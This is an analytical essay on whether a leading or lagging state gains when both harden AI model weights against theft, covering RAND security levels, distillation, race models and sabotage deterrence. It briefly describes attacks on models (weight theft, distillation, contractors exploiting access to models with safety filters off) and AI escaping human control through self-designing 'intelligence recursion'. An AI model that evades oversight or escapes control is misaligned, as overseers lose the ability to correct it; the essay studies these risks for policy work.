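# Whether the AI leader or the laggard gains when both harden their model weights

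## What it means for two states to harden model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers using large amounts of text and other data, and the final set encodes what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer. Hardening means increasing the security around the weights so that fewer kinds of attacker can copy them. Mutual hardening is an arrangement in which two rival states both commit to doing this.

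The arrangement appears to favour the leader, the state with the best models, which would find little worth stealing in its rival's data centres. The laggard, the state behind, may be counting on theft to catch up, so it may have good reason to refuse. Today the United States leads and China is second, though according to researchers in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), China's embrace of openly published models is narrowing the gap.

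### Why a copy is as good as the original

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND focused on weights over an AI company's other assets because they are the product of expensive computing power, data and accumulated improvements in method. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the sum that trained GPT-4 would have paid for roughly 15 trillion tokens of output.

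A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. He still needs computers to run the model, and he needs its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which RAND thinks he might infer from the weights themselves. A developer who offers a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close the accounts of the people who make them, but can't do any of this when a thief runs his own copy. The stolen model will still refuse certain requests if it was trained to, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

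The owner also cannot get stolen weights back. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the copy can be copied again. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that a government may be much less able to respond to an AI emergency once the weights of a powerful model have leaked. They therefore want protection in place before anyone builds such a model.

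The equivalence has one limit. The stolen file gives the thief only the current model, and the developer goes on to train the next one.

### What hardening leaves open

A state that is behind has other ways to learn from the state ahead, and a vault around the weights closes few of them.

One is to steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. According to RAND, these leak more easily than weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, while an engineer can remember a description of its architecture. More people also need to know the architecture, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster. Hardly anyone needs to read out the weights in full, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets staff use the model and resists copying. In a later report, RAND again judged such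 knowledge, which it calls "algorithmic insights", harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation. It did not think the problem hopeless, and drew up a parallel scale of five "insight security levels".

Some of the best-known cases of AI espionage involve know-how. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites the American indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. Such know-how is most useful to a state that has the chips to apply it. Using stolen weights takes far fewer chips, because the training is already done.

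A developer can distill a rival's model without breaking in. It puts many questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the rival's abilities. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accuses Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The line between distillation and theft is not entirely clear. RAND lists distillation among 38 ways of attacking weights, and from the middle of its scale upwards it recommends a cap on how many queries one customer can make. But distillation doesn't require access to the weights file, so a lab that secured its weights perfectly could still have its model distilled if it sold access to the model's answers.

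Misuse of access also differs from theft. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the route had stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors lost access once Anthropic closed the route, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights would have kept the model.

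Finally, some developers publish their weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone may download and run, adjust or inspect; users reach closed models only through an interface that the developer controls. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. An agreement to harden weights can therefore protect only the models that developers keep closed. This limit matters a good deal when one of the two states is China, whose labs publish the weights of so many models.

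### RAND's five levels and where the labs stand

"Secure" means little unless the attacker is specified, so RAND's scale defines each security level (SL) by the most capable attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
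| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
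| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

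The scale rests on expert opinion. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed substantially about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state. Two governments that wrote "SL4" into an agreement would be adopting a standard whose requirements experts dispute.

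For an agreement between states, the important distinction is between SL3 and SL4. A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out terrorists and criminals, but it should not expect to keep out a rival state's intelligence service. Two states could therefore agree to protect every advanced model at SL3 while leaving their own spies able to get in, whereas an agreement on SL5 would aim to keep out spies too. People who disagree about whether mutual hardening hurts the laggard often have different levels in mind.

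The leading American labs are at about SL3 or slightly under it. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating came from two unnamed people, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

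That complaint about precision is fair, but it changes little, because Anthropic's own account is similar. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anthropic had already excluded insiders in May 2025, when it amended a footnote in its safety policy so that its own "ASL-3" security standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, left out all sophisticated insiders as well as those whom a state has recruited or coerced. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. The disagreement is therefore over whether these companies fully meet SL3, and neither side puts them at SL4.

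### Three promises inside one phrase

"Mutual hardening" can include promises to protect one's own weights, not to steal the other side's, and to help the other side protect its own. These promises place quite different burdens on the two states, though people often confuse them.

Hardening means, first, protecting one's own weights, as when an American lab moves its best unreleased model onto an isolated network. The lab and the country benefit whether or not Beijing does anything similar, but development may slow. Rosen says the labs need isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, and Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could delay new models.

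The leader can therefore keep this promise without anyone's consent, and its companies have already made it to some degree. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese, and lists security for weights among the shared elements. The usual argument for going further appeals to American interest alone, and neither of the two proposals discussed here requires China to reciprocate. Arnold wants near-military security for the riskiest models, with government-audited data centres and vetted staff. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, want Washington to help developers protect unreleased models because their theft would reduce the American advantage.

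The same promise may affect the laggard differently. A Chinese lab that publishes its best model has no secret weights to guard. If the promise does not cover that model, it is easy to keep and worth little to Washington. If it requires the lab to stop publishing, China loses a way of winning users abroad, while the United States gives up nothing comparable.

The leader and the laggard differ most plainly in what they give up by promising not to steal. If each state had an agent inside the other's best lab and both governments called their agents off, the laggard would forgo a model better than any it owns. The leader would forgo a model worse than its own, along with whatever the agent could have told it about the rival's progress. It is uncertain how much China would give up. Arnold cites an April 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence could probably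 already access critical American know-how, including weights. This is an estimate of what Chinese intelligence can reach, which is weaker than evidence that it has stolen a particular model.

Helping the other side harden its weights can reveal almost nothing or a great deal, depending on what is shared. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which locks weights to approved hardware. Chinese labs can read it as easily as American ones, so pointing a rival to it would give away no secret. The standard is unproven, though. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which Rosen wants the US government to give its own labs, are far more sensitive. Sharing them with Chinese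 labs would show Beijing what American agencies know about breaking into computers, and perhaps how they do it themselves.

A laggard that installs the leader's security products also has to worry that the leader could use them to gain access. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes deliberate backdoors in security products and tampering with a supplier's equipment. Gladstone AI, as Arnold relates, raised a similar concern in the United States, warning that Chinese-made parts in American data centres could provide back-door access and that China's dominance of the supply chain left few alternatives.

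If American labs could reach SL4 or SL5 soon, the United States would hardly need an agreement with China to keep Chinese spies away from its weights. But it would still need China to show restraint while American labs remain near SL3 and to protect its own advanced models from theft by third parties, because American security can't accomplish either.

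## The argument that the state behind cannot agree

Mutual hardening seems to hurt the laggard more than the leader, so some people conclude that the laggard will refuse to sign an agreement on it, or will sign and then cheat. This asymmetry argument has four premises and a conclusion, and evidence could refute any of them.

1. The leader has little to steal, because its own models are better. This is wrong if the leader needs what its spies learn in the laggard's labs, such as how fast the laggard is closing in, or if tighter security slows the leader's own research.
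2. Theft is a main route by which the laggard can catch up. The premise would break on evidence that stolen weights carry a laggard only a short way. It might lack the chips to use them well, the model might go out of date within months, or distillation and open weights might already supply most of the same abilities.
3. Security that stops terrorists also stops much of the laggard's spying. An isolated network keeps out both. But if labs can reach SL3, which is meant to stop terrorists, without much of what SL4 adds against spies, the laggard can have its protection and keep most of its access.
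4. States care about their position relative to rivals. A laggard may therefore turn down a deal that makes both states safer but leaves it further behind. Cases in which states that were behind accepted such deals, and kept to them, would count against this.
5. So the laggard refuses or cheats. This would be false if terrorists could do so much damage with the leader's model that the laggard wanted it locked away even from its own spies.

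The fifth step does not follow from the first four. They show that the laggard loses something from hardening, but states accept losses when they get enough in return. Here the laggard gets protection from terrorists who would otherwise steal the leader's model.

### How much the laggard must fear terrorists

Suppose hardening cuts the laggard's chance of stealing the leader's best weights in a given year from s0 to s1, and cuts terrorists' chance of stealing them from t0 to t1. Let G be the laggard's gain if it steals the weights, and H the harm it suffers if terrorists steal them.

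Without hardening, the laggard can expect s0 × G − t0 × H in a year. With hardening it can expect s1 × G − t1 × H. The second is larger when

(t0 − t1) × H > (s0 − s1) × G,

which rearranges to

H/G > (s0 − s1) / (t0 − t1).

The left-hand side is how many of its own successful thefts the laggard would give up to avoid one terrorist theft. The right-hand side is how many of the laggard's thefts hardening blocks for each terrorist theft it prevents.

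The threshold can be high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hardening cuts the laggard's yearly chance of stealing the weights from 0.30 to 0.05 and the terrorists' chance from 0.04 to 0.01. The laggard then gains from hardening only if a terrorist theft would hurt it more than about 8.3 times (0.25 / 0.03) as much as its own theft would help it.

Small changes in the terrorists' chances move the threshold a lot, because it is calculated by dividing by a small number. If hardening brought t down only to 0.02, the laggard would need a ratio of 12.5. If t started at 0.06 and fell to 0.01, a ratio of 5 would be enough. Neither government is likely to be able to estimate these chances to within a percentage point, so two well-informed advisers could easily disagree about whether the laggard should sign.

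The threshold also depends on which security measures the two states choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the measures in SL3 cut the terrorists' chance from 0.04 to 0.015 but the laggard's only from 0.30 to 0.25. An agreement limited to these measures would have a threshold of 2. The remaining measures, which cut the two chances further to 0.01 and 0.05, would alone have a threshold of 40. A laggard could sensibly accept the first package and refuse the second, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about overlapping security.

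The condition leaves out at least one factor that favours signing. A laggard that steals the leader's weights holds a second copy, which terrorists can also try to steal. If the laggard guards that copy badly, the laggard's own theft raises t.

### When the laggard also minds the leader's gain

The analysis so far assumes that the laggard weighs only its own gains and losses. Realists, who explain states' behavior by the lack of any authority above them, would call this assumption naive. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state will stay out of an arrangement, even one that would benefit it greatly, if it expects its partners to benefit more, because its security depends on how its capabilities compare with theirs.

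Grieco put this into a formula, U = V − k(W − V). U is the value the state places on an outcome, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is always above zero, measures how much the state minds a gap between the two payoffs. A gap in the partner's favour lowers U, and a gap in the state's own favour raises it.

Suppose that a theft worth G to the laggard lowers the leader's standing by the same amount. Then V is G and W is −G, so by the formula the laggard values the theft at G + 2kG. If a terrorist theft hurts both states equally, the gap is zero and the laggard's loss stays at H. The threshold is therefore multiplied by 1 + 2k. With k at 0.5, it doubles from 8.3 to 16.7.

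Equal harm is a generous assumption. If terrorists would hurt the leader twice as badly as the laggard, a laggard with the same k would see the leader's extra loss as partly offsetting its own, and the threshold would double again to 33.3. If the laggard expected to be the main victim, the threshold would fall.

Even so, Grieco's formula allows some deals that his verbal rule forbids. Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) gives the example of a state that expects 25 units from a deal while its partner gets 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. Under the formula, with k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout presents this as a defect in the formula, but it also shows that a state can care a lot about a gap and still accept the smaller share. Whether a state that cares about relative position will agree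 therefore depends partly on how strong that concern is.

Two other political scientists answered Grieco with models of their own. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), agreed that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. He found that it matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. (In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.)

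The presence of other competitors helps little here, since the United States and China are clearly first and second. The other exception is more promising, because people who favour an AI race tend to picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this picture with payoffs: a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever its rival does. They reject the picture because they think racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI so much that it serves no state's interest.

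Guarding one's own weights has a different structure from racing, because the leader wants to do it whether or not the laggard does the same. A mutual promise not to steal looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, if it would benefit both sides at all, and Snidal's reassurance is weaker in that case.

Robert Powell questioned whether k is a fixed trait of states. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, explains his view that analysts had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, such as whether attackers have an advantage over defenders, and so needs explaining in each case. On this view, k is large if a lead in AI would let one state overpower another, and smaller if it would mainly make some companies richer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that losing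 the race would be far less frightening if winning it did not bring domination.

A model that could decide a contest between great powers would presumably also be more dangerous in the hands of terrorists. The same belief about AI that raises k and G may therefore also raise H, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Grieco maintained his position in his exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He objected that Snidal's assumptions had let Snidal avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. His worry has most force in cases much like a rivalry between two states over a technology with military uses, so setting k at zero would be rash. The value of 0.5 used for k above is invented, as are the probabilities.

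### What the leader would do without an agreement

All these calculations compare signing with a world in which the leader does not harden its weights. But the laggard controls only its own signature, so it should compare signing with what the leader would do if the laggard refused.

Lieshout made this complaint about Grieco's theory in general. A state should measure the gains and losses from a deal against what it expects without one, and Grieco had left that out. Lieshout imagines a state that hates the thought of an ally gaining far more from an alliance than it does, but joins anyway because a common enemy will otherwise destroy it.

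If the leader in the invented example would harden substantially on its own, lowering the laggard's chance of theft to 0.10 and the terrorists' to 0.02, the laggard would lose most of its chances to steal whether or not it signed an agreement. An agreement would add only the last step, to 0.05 and 0.01. The threshold for that step is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, compared with 8.3 for the full reduction. With k at 0.5, the threshold for the last step is 10.

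If the leader would harden fully by itself, the laggard cannot prevent this by refusing an agreement, and its chance of stealing the leader's weights is 0.05 either way. This is the most damaging logical objection to the asymmetry argument, because the conclusion fails even if all four premises are true.

Hardening by the leader alone doesn't always make the rest of an agreement easier to accept, though. If the leader first takes only the SL3 measures from the earlier example, it removes most of the terrorist risk and leaves most of the spying. The package with a threshold of 40 then remains to be negotiated. American labs are already near SL3, so an agreement that took them to SL4 or SL5 might look much like this to Beijing. The laggard would give up its spying for a small further reduction in a risk that the leader had already reduced for its own reasons.

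The objection depends on whether the leader would harden its weights without an agreement. The leader has its own reasons to do so, and a laggard that refuses an agreement so it can keep stealing gives the leader another reason to hurry. But the strictest security measures slow research, and a company may put them off while its competitors do the same. An agreement would change the laggard's prospects only to the extent that the leader would otherwise delay.

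For the same reason, cheating would have limited benefits for the laggard. If it signed and kept spying, it would break its promise not to steal, but it would face the same hardened servers as if it had never signed. It could also cheat by failing to secure its own weights, but both states would then bear the risk of terrorists stealing them.

### What models of AI races imply

Researchers have built formal models of AI races for more than a decade. The models below do not include weight theft itself, so applying them to hardening takes some inference. They do bear on the assumption that a laggard always gains by narrowing the gap, which proponents of the asymmetry argument rarely defend.

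*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risks when a rival is close behind.

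The laggard faces those risks too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to two states and worked out the laggard's payoff in the limiting case where the state with the better performance always wins. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.4. If a theft halved the lead, the leader's safety would fall to 0.4 and the laggard's payoff to 0.2. To exceed its original payoff of 0.4, the laggard would have to overtake the leader by more than 0.2.

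Here G is negative for any theft that narrows the gap without closing it, so the laggard should welcome hardening even if there were no terrorists. This result depends heavily on the level of enmity. When enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing however far behind it is, so it loses nothing by narrowing the gap. The result also assumes that luck plays no part. If the weaker state sometimes wins, narrowing the gap improves its odds, which may be worth the extra danger.

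*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which states learn over time. In each period, they choose whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, Stafford and colleagues find that it cuts corners to gamble on winning, and may push the leader into taking greater risks as well. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up. This gives the leader some reason for caution, because hardening that leaves a hostile rival stuck just behind could make that rival more reckless.

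#### What happens when rivals know less about each other

Spies who steal files also learn about a rival's progress. It is disputed whether the world is safer without that knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. By their formulas, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 face a 25% chance of disaster if neither knows any capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if each knows both. Nearly all of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which hardening would not prevent. Removing their knowledge of each other's capability would lower the chance of disaster by only about two percentage points.

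Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and their results are more mixed. In one case they study, both states know each other's capabilities, which represents, among other things, a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. The states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they discover they are close. In their model, open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small advantage in performance is very likely to decide the race.

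The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how ignorance of a rival's progress can speed up a race. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when Washington learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But seeing a rival's progress can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated Soviet progress and started the space race in earnest.

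Two models give further reasons to be wary of secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If rivals see each other's internal progress only after a delay, each can build a bigger lead before the other responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to quit first.

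States can harden their weights and still learn what each other's models can do. A rival can test any model that is on sale, and governments could disclose the capabilities of unreleased ones. But security measures that also hid unreleased models from foreign intelligence would remove some of the information that restraint depends on.

#### Which state holds out

In models of agreements to slow or stop a race, the leader is often the reluctant party. Fudenberg and Koh describe two patterns, all-out racing and restraint. Under restraint, a firm that is behind always races, while the firm in front goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research supports, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Only restraint survives when the risk of disaster is high, only all-out racing survives when it is low, and either can happen in between. They model firms, but think the results might apply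 to the United States and China.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar view of which side would refuse to agree. They consider an agreement that two powers enforce with AI chips that can prove or restrict what they compute. If the agreement is worth 1 to each side, a state should keep to it when the value of winning a race, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by its own chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should defect only if that gives it at least a 74% chance of winning.

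The decision to join follows the same rule, except that the two sides start with different odds. If the chance of catastrophe rises to 20% and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.96 to the leader and only 0.24 to the laggard. The agreement is then barely attractive to the leader, while the laggard should be eager to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard might have to offer concessions to bring the leader in. They treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and may make defection look less tempting than it is.

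These results seem to contradict the asymmetry argument, but the two concern different agreements. Aarne and Petrie's treaty restrains the race that the leader expects to win, while an agreement to harden weights lets the race continue and takes away one of the laggard's ways of competing.

The most detailed model of a leader and a follower, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), has the follower advance through both its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. For both figures to hold, about 81% of the follower's early progress has to come from diffusion. That percentage follows from targets in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured it.

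If better security halved the rate of diffusion, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. That is a real loss, and it supports the premise that the laggard depends on the leader. But diffusion, as Gan uses the term, includes the general spread of knowledge from the frontier, much of which would continue even if the weights were perfectly secure, so hardening weights alone should delay the follower less.

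The laggard could also gain. A leader that is harder to catch can pause for longer while safety research proceeds. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 29% when the leader pauses for 12 months. It falls to 25% if diffusion is halved, and to 18% if the leader uses the extra time to pause for about 15 months. The laggard would also benefit from this lower risk, which is not included in the H/G condition. However, it would have to trust the leader to pause, and a leader that felt secure might keep developing AI without pausing.

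Gan then asks when both states would agree to a joint pause. Each gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from an open race. A state that secretly advances undetected gets 3.2, and a state that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. The follower therefore gains from a deal that freezes it in second place by avoiding some of the danger and expense of racing. The deal holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each state no more than that state gains by cooperating.

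A secret programme becomes harder to detect in time as the pause goes on. Because computing power keeps growing, such a programme would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth.

One variation on the main example comes close to the reasoning behind the asymmetry argument. The main example gives each state an equal share of control in an open race. If the leader could expect 55% instead, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, so monitoring would have to keep the follower in the agreement. The agreement would then be sustainable only until month 10.8, or until month 2.9 if the leader could expect 60%.

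The dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, assumed that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and left out the danger that inspectors might learn military secrets. The comparison with hardening is more useful. Gan's follower accepts second place because the leader also stops. Hardening alone would let the leader continue, so a laggard would want a large reduction in the terrorist threat or something else of value, such as shared technology, an idea that Stafford and Trager (2022) take in *IAEA Solution* from the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

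## What the state ahead gives up

The laggard's labs probably hold few weights worth copying, so the leader loses little when it can no longer steal them. The asymmetry argument begins with the broader premise that the leader loses almost nothing from mutual hardening. But the leader has other uses for access to the laggard's labs, and it has to pay to secure its own. A laggard that can no longer steal may also try something more dangerous.

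### Watching the laggard

A leader spies on the laggard largely to learn how close it is. Overestimating or underestimating the laggard's progress can be dangerous, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If Washington saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a surge in AI research, it might sabotage a harmless project. If it missed an important new kind of model, it might respond too late.

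*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the decision to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, depends on such an estimate. If the United States builds it, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which Washington regards as just as disastrous as losing control of its own system, whether or not China keeps control. So the United States builds. On these assumptions, it should hold back only if it puts the chance of China building below 10%. A government that would put that chance at 5% with a good source inside a Chinese lab, and at 20% without one, would build only because it lacked the source.

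The United States may not see much inside Chinese AI labs now. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. *The Cipher Brief*, quoted in Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary, took this to mean that American intelligence had done little more than initial research on the company. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a government that they must assist on demand and that faces few limits on surveillance at home. If he is right, the leader has little access to lose when both sides harden their weights. But one surprise in early 2025 is weak evidence, and a state with few sources may value each of them more.

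Hardening also leaves much visible. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any state could hide a superintelligence project, since others can watch its energy use, construction sites, supply chains and researchers' movements. Anyone can examine the models that Chinese labs publish. Outsiders can't easily see new algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning more from less data, which Arnold considers as important as chips and data centres. DeepSeek's developers cited such advances among the reasons for R1's low cost. Because these advances exist in people's heads and internal documents, a lab that isolates its network and vets its staff to protect its weights will protect many of them too. The leader therefore mainly loses its view of the laggard's methods and unreleased models.

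A promise not to steal would make it even harder for the leader to monitor the laggard. An agent who reads a lab's internal messages to judge its progress also learns how the lab made that progress, and Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring and theft. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying. An AI agreement could likewise ban copying weights without mentioning monitoring, and a leader that wanted to keep watching the laggard would prefer those terms.

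The leader could instead ask for inspections, but it would then face what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security tradeoff. They argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to endanger the state that submits to it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that the problem is worst for technologies whose civilian and military uses look alike and which are used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss the tradeoff, concede that AI in general fits that description, but they make an exception for superintelligence projects, which would stand apart in very large data centres. This exception helps less with the security around weights, because an inspector who checks whether the protections work learns something about how to defeat them.

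### The price of tighter security at home

Katzke and Futerman warn that the isolation and close staff monitoring required at RAND's upper security levels may be very expensive and deter the best researchers. They add that such security tends to concentrate the work in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja also expect, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that defending American AI projects in the near term would take so much time and effort that it would "trade off heavily with competitiveness". But they include defences against missiles and blocked chip supplies as well as hackers. Hardware worth billions of dollars sits in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Protecting weights alone should take much less time and effort, though neither pair of authors gives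 a figure.

The loss of foreign talent is harder to estimate than the cost of guards and hardware. A lab that worries about recruitment by Chinese intelligence can turn away Chinese nationals, or vet them so slowly that they go elsewhere. Some would go home, which would help the laggard directly. The lab could then lose other researchers too, since top researchers like to work where other top researchers are. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this preference helped concentrate talent at Google DeepMind in 2019. But a lab that hires freely gives a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe or threaten.

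A rough calculation shows how much a leader should let hardening slow its research to protect its lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in the years to 2025. Suppose that one theft would wipe out such a lead, and that hardening cuts the yearly chance of theft from 0.30 to 0.05, the invented figures used earlier. Hardening then saves the leader an expected 1.5 months of lead a year (0.25 × 6). The leader would be worse off if hardening slowed American research by more than 12.5% (1.5 months in twelve) while Chinese labs worked at full speed. If a theft wiped out only half the lead, the limit would be about 6%. The leader could tolerate a larger slowdown if hardening slowed the laggard too, though Chinese labs that publish their best models might hardly slow at all.

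### Sabotage as a means of deterrence

In early 2025 Hendrycks published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It contains the best-known argument that AI projects can be too secure. They call their thesis Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. This threat should discourage any state from openly bidding for dominance. It differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack.

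Hendrycks and Khoja say that an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers, would clearly justify sabotage. They argue that it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or escape human control altogether.

The threat relies on a series of escalating measures. The first is spying, which a state needs to learn what its rival is doing and where. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney ranks the attacks above it, some from the original strategy and some his own additions. He starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by deniable acts such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, then the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme attacks use nuclear weapons, either against AI infrastructure or detonated high above the United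 States to burn out electronics across the country. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to use the more extreme measures.

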